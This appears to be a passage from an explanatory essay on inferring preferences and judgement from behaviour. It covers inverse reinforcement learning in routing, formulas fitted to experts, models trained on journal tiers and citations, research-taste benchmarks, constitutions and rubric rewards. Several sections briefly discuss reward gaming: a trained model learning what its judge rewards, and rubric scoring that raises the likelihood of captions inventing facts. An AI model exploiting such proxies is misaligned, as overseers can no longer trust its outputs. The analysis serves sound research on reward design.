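The zones raise the same doubt. JPT Optimization points out that their labels also appear on the sheets drivers use to load their vans, and suggests that each bag of parcels may hold one zone. A driver who finishes a zone could then fold up the empty bag and easily find the next parcels. If so, going zone by zone is sensible because of how the warehouse packs the van, not because of what drivers know about the streets. A program that had learned this habit as a preference could give poor advice if Amazon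 changed how it packed its vans.

### Learned costs in Google Maps

Google has applied inverse reinforcement learning to route suggestions on a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* uses 110 million trips by people navigating with the app to learn costs for a worldwide road network. Learning a cost for each stretch of road has a practical advantage over copying drivers' turns directly, because the same costs work for any destination. Google can calculate them once and use a fast search to answer each request.

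The researchers measured how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a person took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9 percent of car trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8 percent. The learned costs reached 49.6 percent, a relative gain of about 16 percent over the hand-tuned version. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller set of places, the gain was about 24 percent.

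Some of the improvement came from correcting the map. In Nottingham, Google's data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the program learned to favour it without anyone reporting the error. But the method can learn people's errors just as easily, and the researchers acknowledge that some of what it learns won't reflect what travellers want. Because the trips came from people using navigation, Google's earlier suggestions had probably influenced many of them too, as Amazon's had influenced its drivers.

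### Why many objectives fit the same decisions

The driver example fixed the cost of a kilometre at 1. If the program can choose that cost as well, it can set the costs of both the kilometre and the turn to zero. Every route then has a total cost of zero, so whichever route the driver took was among the lowest-cost options. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, but it is useless for choosing what to do next because it rates every option the same.

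Other costs that fit the decisions equally well are harder to spot. Suppose the cost of every link into one of Amazon's zones rises by 5 units. A tour enters each of its zones once, so every tour through that zone costs 5 more and the cheapest tour stays the cheapest. The cost of a single link therefore means little until someone compares it with the costs of the alternatives, although Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest reading a raised cost as a sign that drivers like a link less.

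The learned weights also depend on which rules the designer includes. Holani and colleagues simulated a factory planner who cared mainly about total financial return but never made more than five products at one site. When their method could learn limits of this kind, it gave total return a weight of 48.8 and two other aims a weight of 1 each. Without these limits, all three weights were 1. The method had treated the planner's rule as a preference, and the weights no longer showed the planner's main aim.

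People's mistaken beliefs create a deeper problem. Suppose a driver only wants to save time but wrongly believes that turning across traffic takes three minutes, when it takes one. This driver will make the same choices as someone who knows the true time but dislikes the turn enough to spend two extra minutes avoiding it. A good navigation program should suggest the turn to the first driver and not to the second, but it cannot distinguish them by their past routes.

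Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Behaviour results from a goal and a way of pursuing it, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. The driver may want short routes and choose well, but could in principle want long routes and always choose the worst one by that standard, or have no goal and follow a fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. In practice, drivers who missed time windows may not have cared about them, may have misjudged the time or may have had too many parcels, and you can't tell which from the routes alone.

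### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Zero costs are the easiest of these problems to avoid. One way is to require the person's choice to beat the alternatives by a margin. If the margin is 0.5 and a kilometre costs $w$, the driver's first two choices give

$$12w + 0.5 \le 10w + t \quad\text{and}\quad 15w + t + 0.5 \le 18w$$

Setting both costs to zero now fails, because 0.5 is not less than 0. The smallest costs that meet both conditions are 1 for a kilometre and 2.5 for the turn. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use a margin that grows with the number of links on which two tours differ, so a very different tour must have a much higher cost than the driver's.

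Another way is to assume that people make random errors, and that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the maximum entropy method, which Google's researchers built on, the probability of a route $x$ falls exponentially with its cost:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-F_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-F_\theta(x')}}$$

With two routes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. If a kilometre costs 1 and the turn 2.5, each of the driver's first two choices has a probability of 62 percent, so the chance of both is 39 percent. If everything costs zero, each choice has a probability of 50 percent and the chance of both is 25 percent, so the zero costs no longer fit as well as the sensible ones. This assumption also lets a program learn from a driver who occasionally takes a bad route. It doesn't help with the driver who is wrong about how long a turn takes, since that error is the same every time.

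More varied situations narrow the range further. If the driver had faced the choice between 10 and 12 km every day, a thousand choices of the longer route would have shown only that the driver was willing to drive at least 2 km further to avoid the turn. One choice between different distances set the upper limit. Variety can also separate causes that usually occur together. If Amazon had packed some vans without regard to zones, their routes would have shown whether drivers went zone by zone because of the bags.

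To distinguish a goal from a consistent mistake, a designer needs either an assumption about what people know or evidence beyond their past choices. If a driver keeps avoiding a turn, a navigation company could tell the driver that the turn takes one minute and see whether the driver starts taking it. If not, the company could ask why, or ask the driver to compare routes with their true times shown.

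## Can a system trained on expert judgement judge better than the experts?

A system that learns from past decisions picks up people's consistent mistakes, such as a driver's wrong belief about how long a turn takes, but not necessarily their inconsistent ones. This is why a simple formula fitted to an expert's own verdicts can predict the truth better than the expert does.

### A formula fitted to a clinician

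Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores that came closest to that clinician's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to set the weights, yet for 25 of the 29 clinicians, the formula's ratings correlated more strongly with the diagnoses than the clinician's own ratings did. The average gain was small, but when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than their clinicians in 72 percent of comparisons.

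| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average of all 29 clinicians | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Best clinician | 0.39 |
| Best formula fitted to a single clinician | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

An equation that Goldberg took from earlier research explains the gain. It splits a clinician's accuracy into two parts:

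$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

$R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and it is 0.46 here. $G$ is how closely the clinician's formula agrees with that best one, and it averages 0.68. Their product, 0.31, is the accuracy of the typical formula. $R_s$ is how well the formula predicts the clinician's own ratings. It would be 1 for someone who applied the same weights every time, but it averaged 0.77, which lowers the first part to 0.24.

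The second part is what clinicians gain when they depart from their formula for a good reason, such as noticing an informative combination of scores. $C$ measures how well those departures track the truth. It averaged 0.08, which adds back about 0.05 of the 0.07 that the typical clinician lost by departing from the formula.

Averaging many clinicians' ratings also removes most of their random errors, which is why a formula fitted to the panel's average did not improve on it. But the average requires all 29 clinicians to rate every patient, while a formula takes no more of their time once it has been fitted.

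Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes several studies in which formulas beat the human judges. In one, graduate students predicted other students' grades, and the formula beat every one of them. The only published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers, who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74 percent of the firms, and their formulas 72 percent. However, some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and refitted the formulas, 72 percent of the formulas beat their loan officers.

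Consistency may not be the whole explanation. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that even weighted sums with random weights did better than real judges. If so, the expert's particular weights may matter less than having a fixed rule. Dawes's later article argues that people are good at knowing what to look for, and whether more of it is a good or bad sign, but bad at combining several pieces of information.

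In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula combining the coded features did. The formula's weights came from the survival times, not from the doctors' ratings. The doctors had identified features that predicted survival without knowing how much each one mattered.

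### Shared bias and missing information

A formula fitted to experts' judgements reproduces any mistake they make consistently. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of such formulas, describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to their ratings matched them closely but barely predicted the actual yield. The experts had given too much weight to the length of the ear. Asking more experts would not have helped, because they shared this mistake. But the formula made the mistake visible by showing how much weight they gave to length.

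A formula also can't use information that nobody has coded for it. A psychologist on a suicide hotline might notice something in a caller's voice, but a formula has only the entries on a form, such as the number of past attempts and whether the caller has a weapon. Goldberg's clinicians didn't have this advantage, because they worked from the same questionnaire as the formulas. Dawes likewise says only that the wider research found no case of people beating statistical prediction when both had the same coded information.

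### Language models trained on journal placement

Language models remove part of this limitation because they can take in a text without anyone first turning it into scores. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to judge research ideas. They assume that a field's standards are collective tacit knowledge, which its journals apply even though no single reviewer can state it.

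Gong and colleagues reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it, without the methods, the results or the names of the authors and journal. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and the task was to work out the journal's tier from the pitch. For management research, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models (trained existing models further) on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers. They tested these models on 120 newer pitches, 30 from each tier, and gave the same pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers and 11 leading general-purpose models.

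| Judge | Correct tier (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 |
| General-purpose models, average | 31.1 |
| Individual junior researchers, average | 31.7 |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2 |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8 |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8 |
| Majority vote of editors | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2 |

The most accurate fine-tuned model, at 59.2 percent, was also one of the smallest, with 4 billion parameters. The editors' figure is uncertain because each pitch had only about three ratings from editors, and the figure excludes 31 pitches on which their votes tied. But juniors gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority did no better, so the small number of editor ratings is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

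Fine-tuning also worked in the seven other fields, where the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. Across all eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9 percent. Only management had a human comparison, so nobody knows whether psychology editors would also have found their field's tiers easy to predict.

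In every field, the fine-tuned models were also more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas the editors were not noticeably so. The models were right an average of 94.6 percent of the time on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, although that is only 12 pitches in management and 20 in each other field. The probabilities that GPT-5.5 assigned to its answers differed from its accuracy by about 63 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the best-calibrated fine-tuned model. Gong and colleagues therefore propose letting their models decide the clearest cases and leaving uncertain ones to people.

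### What the journal tier measures

The models predicted journal placement better than the editors did, but this doesn't show that they were better at recognising good ideas. Journals judge a whole article, including methods and results that neither the editors nor the models were given in this test. The pitches also came from finished articles, so earlier reviewers may have shaped their framing, and the test left out ideas that no journal published. Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy and warn that a model trained on it may inherit journals' preference for incremental work.

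Follow-up tests by Gong and colleagues suggest that the models learned a mixture of general standards and habits specific to a field or period. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the accuracy of a large model, GPT-4.1, fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent. A smaller one, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, so most of its advantage had depended on the fuller text. Models trained on management averaged only 32 to 38 percent in the other fields. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 percent. The version trained on older articles called too many pitches "exceptional", apparently because the top journals had since become harder to get into.

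Part of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from placing the boundaries between tiers more accurately. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 general-purpose models never used "limited". The editors agreed somewhat on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries in different places. The gap narrowed considerably when the task was to pick the better of two pitches. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose the one from the higher tier 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 76.0 percent for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. The general-purpose models could therefore already predict fairly well which pitch the field would prefer, but the four-way classification hid much of this ability.

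### Judges trained on citations

Citations record what researchers did with a paper after it appeared. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to build about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one paper. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

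The 30-billion-parameter judge was right on 82.7 percent of test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two papers switched order. The judge did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in its training data. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the main test with no special training, so training gave a fairly small open model an ability that a leading general-purpose model already had.

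Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. An editor deciding whether to pursue an idea has none of that information. The objection is fair if the aim is to reproduce the editor's decision. But citations are better than journal tiers for finding ideas that other researchers will use, though they also reflect fashion. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge favours a paper on an optimisation method partly because methods for generating training data go out of date faster. That is a sensible way to predict attention, but it may have little to do with which paper was better.

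Tong and colleagues also used the judge as a reward model to train a second system that proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, this system wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. After training, the system's ideas did better in other evaluations than its earlier ones, but the new ideas have no citation record, so their impact is still unknown.

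### Investors' judgements of documents

Companies have begun to train models on their own experts' judgement in the same way. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a project by the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines. The project covers six tasks from investors' daily reading, such as deciding whether a news article would matter to a senior investor. The investors found the tasks easy but had trouble explaining how they did them.

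Leading models agreed with the investors' labels about 50 percent of the time when given a plain description of each task. Instructions written by experts raised agreement to between 74 and 78 percent, below the 80 percent that investors wanted before they would rely on a system. Su and colleagues say that a model they trained on investors' labels beat every general-purpose model they tested and cost much less.

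Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service that Bridgewater used for the training, and Bridgewater benefits if competitors can't get its investors' judgement from a public model. The newest model in their comparison of prompts was Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, so stronger models may since have narrowed the gap. The tasks also vary in how much judgement they test, since two of them consist of finding where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. The results were scored against the investors' own labels, so they don't show whether the selected documents led to better investments.

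### Two tests of research judgement

Two 2026 benchmarks use different standards to test whether AI models have good judgement about research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures their agreement with researchers in AI safety, where many proposals concern risks from future systems and nobody can yet check which ones would prove useful.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched another's only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons.

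Other researchers would agree with the recorded choice on these pairs of proposals an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to.

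*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead. It gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code throughout. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two trying each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

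The main score compares the computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for the experts.

The experts still had some better habits. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 model solutions. None of these contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either.

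Claude Opus 5, one of several models that took both tests, performed near chance on *TASTE* but was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems, with a score of 1.12. These results don't necessarily conflict, because *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and lets it learn from each result, whereas *TASTE* tests whether it can judge if a proposal is worth starting, with no feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for those four problems, Opus 5's score fell to 0.54, though the experts had known the method. The drop was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a clear measure of progress accounts for some of the model's success. According to a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, it is uncertain how well judgement learned on checkable problems will carry over to problems that can't be checked.

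Only a test that checks judgements against results, as *TasteVal* does, can show that a model judges better than the experts. Suppose researchers pick the better of two proposals 80 percent of the time. A model that always picked the better one would agree with them on only 80 percent of pairs, while a model that copied all their mistakes would agree on 100 percent. But a test of results needs results that arrive quickly, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test which problems the models would choose to work on. *TASTE* can cover such choices, as long as its users accept researchers' opinions as the standard.

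Judgement can also be tested against what a field does next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals often matched a field's general directions but seldom its concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* reports that proposals that departed from human work tended to be weaker, although a mismatch could in principle mean that a model had found something researchers overlooked.

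### Copying a verdict or predicting an outcome

When a reliable record of outcomes exists, it is usually better to train on that than on expert judgement. In Goldberg's data, a formula that added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for a formula fitted to a typical clinician's judgements. Known diagnoses had helped earlier researchers choose those five scores. Experts still have to decide what to record, as the doctors did with their biopsies, but the weights can be fitted to the outcomes.

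Sometimes the experts' approval is itself the goal, and there is no further outcome to predict. For example, a newspaper may want front pages that its editors like. A model can then beat an individual editor only by being more consistent or by coming closer to the editors' collective judgement. Training on several editors' verdicts helps with both.

The hardest cases are those where the outcome people care about takes years to appear, such as whether a research idea turns out to be important. Expert verdicts may then be the only plentiful data, and the disagreements behind *TASTE* suggest how far to trust them. In the recorded discussions, 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work. Another 21 percent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Later results could settle many of the factual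 disagreements, so a developer who trains on verdicts now should keep the experts' predictions and check them as results come in. The developer also has to choose whose weighting of importance, novelty and feasibility to copy, because no result will settle which is right.

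## Can the judgement be written as instructions for another model to apply?

Suppose a newspaper wants a system to write photo captions, and its editors say the captions should be vivid. An ordinary program can't check that, so before language models, a designer had to find a measurable proxy for vividness or ask a person to judge every caption. A language model can read the instruction and the caption and judge whether the caption follows it. Written instructions can convey much of a judgement this way, as Bridgewater's experts found with their document tasks.

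### From constitutions to rubrics

The AI company Anthropic used written instructions to train a chatbot in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). The instructions, called a "constitution", were a short list of principles in plain English, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. In the first stage, the model answered a request, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read two answers and chose the one that better fit a given principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, as RLHF does with people's choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but nobody had to label which answers were harmful.

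The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is far longer and contains more explanation of reasons than lists of rules. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, for its models.

A rubric can be specific to one task or even one request, whereas a constitution has to cover every request, so much of it is general. The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers mark essays against lists of criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers used written criteria mainly to evaluate models until 2023, and after that increasingly to train them. The most fine-grained rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

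### Training on a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the marks on such a rubric as the reward for reinforcement learning. Say the newspaper's model has to caption a photograph of a flooded street from a reporter's notes. First, a person or another language model writes criteria for this caption and labels each one by importance. An AI judge then marks every criterion as met (1) or not met (0). If $c_j(x,y)$ is the mark that caption $y$ gets on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

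$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The table shows this for three captions, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to their four labels.

| Criterion | Weight | Caption A | Caption B | Caption C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the street and the day (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids claims the reporter has not confirmed (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says how high the water rose (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
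| Is vivid (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Caption A, for example, earns 2.6 of the 2.9 available points. The training algorithm compares each caption's reward with the average for the same request, which is 0.67 here. It then makes A more likely, C less likely, and B very slightly more likely. B's likelihood rises even though it reports two unconfirmed deaths, because its other merits make up for the error.

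A newspaper would presumably want the opposite. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a toolkit for AI judges that allows negative weights for faults. It subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the total positive weight and raises any negative result to zero. If an unconfirmed claim loses 2 points, B's reward falls to 0, while A gets 0.85 and C gets 0.15. Training then makes B less likely. So training on the same criteria can make a model more or less likely to invent facts, depending on how the rubric adds up the marks.

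In the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, language models used reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then produced 16 answers to each question in training, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The researchers also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but the judge decides how to weight the criteria, so nobody can check how each one affected the score.

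Training with rubrics brought relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on a judge's score without any rubric. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, written by doctors, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from learning what that judge rewards. The smaller gain is stronger evidence that rubrics taught the model something useful, because the science questions have known answers.

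A second experiment trained the model on some HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model, given a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric that a model wrote without help was barely better than giving the judge a good reference answer to compare with. The best results came from rubrics that drew on expert knowledge, either directly or through the reference answer. Criteria written for each question worked better than generic ones used for every question, such as "the response is concise".

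The exact weights mattered little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. This fits Dawes's view that knowing what to look for matters more than the weights.

The judge doesn't have to be a better writer than the model it trains. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026), a model wrote several stories and chose one by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, tended to prefer the chosen stories to ones the model had written in a single attempt, and this preference grew with the number of stories the model could choose from. The researchers then trained the model with an unchanging copy of itself as the judge. The judge compared stories on one criterion at a time, and the researchers added a new criterion to the reward every 100 training steps. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original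 model's 70.5 percent of the time.

### Extracting criteria from unexplained choices

If an editor can choose between two photographs but can't write a rubric, a model can propose the criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for generated and edited images. A vision-language model receives a request, two images and the person's choice, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. In a separate step, a model checks whether the criteria lead to that choice. If they don't, the first model revises them, discarding them after a set number of failures. The method makes five such attempts for every pair. A language model then merges the surviving criteria into one organised rubric, which the judge uses for all later images. This requires only a small number of human choices and no retraining of the judge.

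In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train two models with a method called Rubric-ARM. One model reads a request and writes a rubric for it. The other, the judge, uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers. Both start by imitating examples and then take turns learning. With the rubric writer fixed, the judge earns a reward of 1 whenever it picks the answer preferred in the data. Then the judge is fixed, and the rubric writer earns 1 whenever its rubric leads the judge to that answer. The judge goes first because early rubrics vary a lot, and a rubric writer learning from an unreliable judge would get a very noisy signal. With two 8-billion-parameter models, Rubric-ARM improved on earlier methods by an average of 4.7 percent across nine tests of reward models.

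Both methods reward criteria that lead to the right choice, even if they aren't the person's reasons. Suppose an editor picks a photo of an empty flooded street over one of the mayor wading through the water. A model might attribute the choice to sharper focus, and that explanation would pass the check if the street photo is sharper. Collecting more varied choices would help rule out such explanations, as it does when a program infers a driver's preferences from past routes.

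Extraction can also lose the part of the judgement that is hardest to state. If none of its attempted wordings leads to the editor's choice, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* discards them, and that choice contributes nothing to the rubric. Rubric-ARM writes its criteria before reading the answers, so it can't reward a strength that the criteria don't cover. Measuring the articulability gap, as Spangher and colleagues did, would show how much of the judgement is missing.

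### Judging images and robots

The rubrics from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* made vision-language models somewhat better at predicting people's choices between images. The table shows the percentage of image pairs on which each model agreed with people, without and with a rubric.

| Judge | New images, HPDv3 | New images, MM-RewardBench2 | Edited images, MM-RewardBench2 | Edited images, EditReward-Bench |
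|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 59.2 → 65.5 | 54.0 → 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 57.5 → 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 61.2 → 63.3 |

Even the best judge disagreed with people on 21 to 37 percent of pairs, partly because people disagree with each other. General-purpose judges carried over to new kinds of images better than HPSv3, a specialised reward model trained on human choices between images. HPSv3 scored 76.9 percent on the first test but only 60.2 percent on the second.

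The larger effect was on consistency. Without a rubric, the judges' results differed by 30 to 35 percentage points depending on which image came first. The difference was still 28 to 32 points with rubrics that a model wrote without human examples, but fell to 9 to 10 points with human-guided rubrics.

The judge's choices can also train an image generator. For each request, the generator makes two images, and the one that the judge prefers earns a positive reward and the other a negative one. Trained this way, the generator FLUX.1-dev went from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the objects a request asked for. Gains for an image editor were much smaller, from 7.54 to 7.85 on one test. GenEval is a fairly literal test, so the result shows that the images followed instructions better, but not that viewers found them more striking. (Developers can also combine a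 rubric with a reward model trained on people's choices.)

A vision-language model can judge a robot from camera images in much the same way. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models* (Rocamonde and colleagues, 2023), the reward was how well an image of a simulated humanoid matched a short description, such as one of a kneeling robot. The humanoid learned to kneel and to do the splits, but not to stand on one leg. In *TrustRoboReward*, even the best small model's verdicts on robots agreed only moderately with people's. A camera may also miss something important, such as whether a gripper is crushing what it holds.

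Language models can also write a reward as code. In *Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was given a description of a robot task and the simulator's code, and wrote several reward functions. The researchers trained a simulated robot on each one, and GPT-4 then revised the best using a report on how training had gone. The resulting rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83 percent of 29 tasks. Code takes little compute to run and gives the same answer every time. But Eureka chose the best reward function using a separate measure of success for each task, so someone had already defined success. If a judgement has no such measure, a person has to look at the behaviour and say what is wrong with it.

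### When AI judges prefer AI writing

In September 2026, Meta published evidence that AI judges can be badly wrong about writing (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*). The researchers took well-written computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then judged which version was better, and preferred the AI version to the expert's original in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the AI version scored higher every time.

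The judges may have been right, since a model can write a better introduction than a researcher. But other comparisons suggest AI judges have tastes that many careful readers don't share. In the LessWrong post *on slop 1*, the author compared human paragraphs with a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human version in 90 percent of cases. The AI judge preferred it in 5 percent. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* tested prompts that made a model's analyses of documents more structured. AI judges from three model families all favoured the structured analyses, but four experts in the documents' fields were split.

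Meta's rubrics went wrong by listing claims, methods and results that the section had to convey. A replacement introduction that summarised the whole paper therefore earned high marks, and the human author lost marks for details left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues assumed that the published sections were better than the AI versions and searched for rubrics that would score them higher, rather than asking experts to write better criteria. One model wrote rubrics from a set of instructions, and a judge used them to score both versions of each section. Another model looked at the cases where the AI version had scored higher and revised the instructions. In five papers kept for checking, the human sections at first scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the AI versions, but at the best point in the search they scored 2.76 points higher. The new rubrics gave credit for selecting what to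 include, writing economically and keeping to the section's purpose.

This resembles adversarial training, except that people can read the rubrics that separate real examples from generated ones. It has the same weakness, because the rubrics can rely on any difference between human and AI text, even a superficial one. Li and colleagues told the model revising the rubrics to avoid superficial differences. They also compared human papers of varying quality with GPT-5.6's versions. The human versions scored 1.39 points higher for the best-written papers but only 0.37 points higher for the worst-written ones, so the rubrics were measuring more than whether a person had written the text.

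The researchers then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized model. After the first round, they wrote new rubrics aimed at its remaining faults and trained it again. On a scale where the human original scores 10, its lowest score under three sets of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 9.6. In other experiments, a single round raised its score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but raised its score for Wikipedia sections only from 2.7 to 4.0.

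The rubrics look worse in the separate scores for papers. The first round of training raised the model's score under the first set of rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0, but lowered its score under the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. GPT-5.6's sections scored 11.5 under the second set, well above the human originals. Each set seems to have described the faults of the model it was aimed at more than a general standard for good sections.

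The researchers themselves made the study's only 38 human judgements. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 for their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories. Results this lopsided are unlikely to be luck, so the training probably improved this model. But they didn't compare its writing with that of human experts or leading models in these tests. The 38 judgements are therefore too narrow to support the claim that the team had solved the problem of "AI slop", a common name for poor machine-written text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the Meta researcher Jason Weston made that claim when he announced the work.

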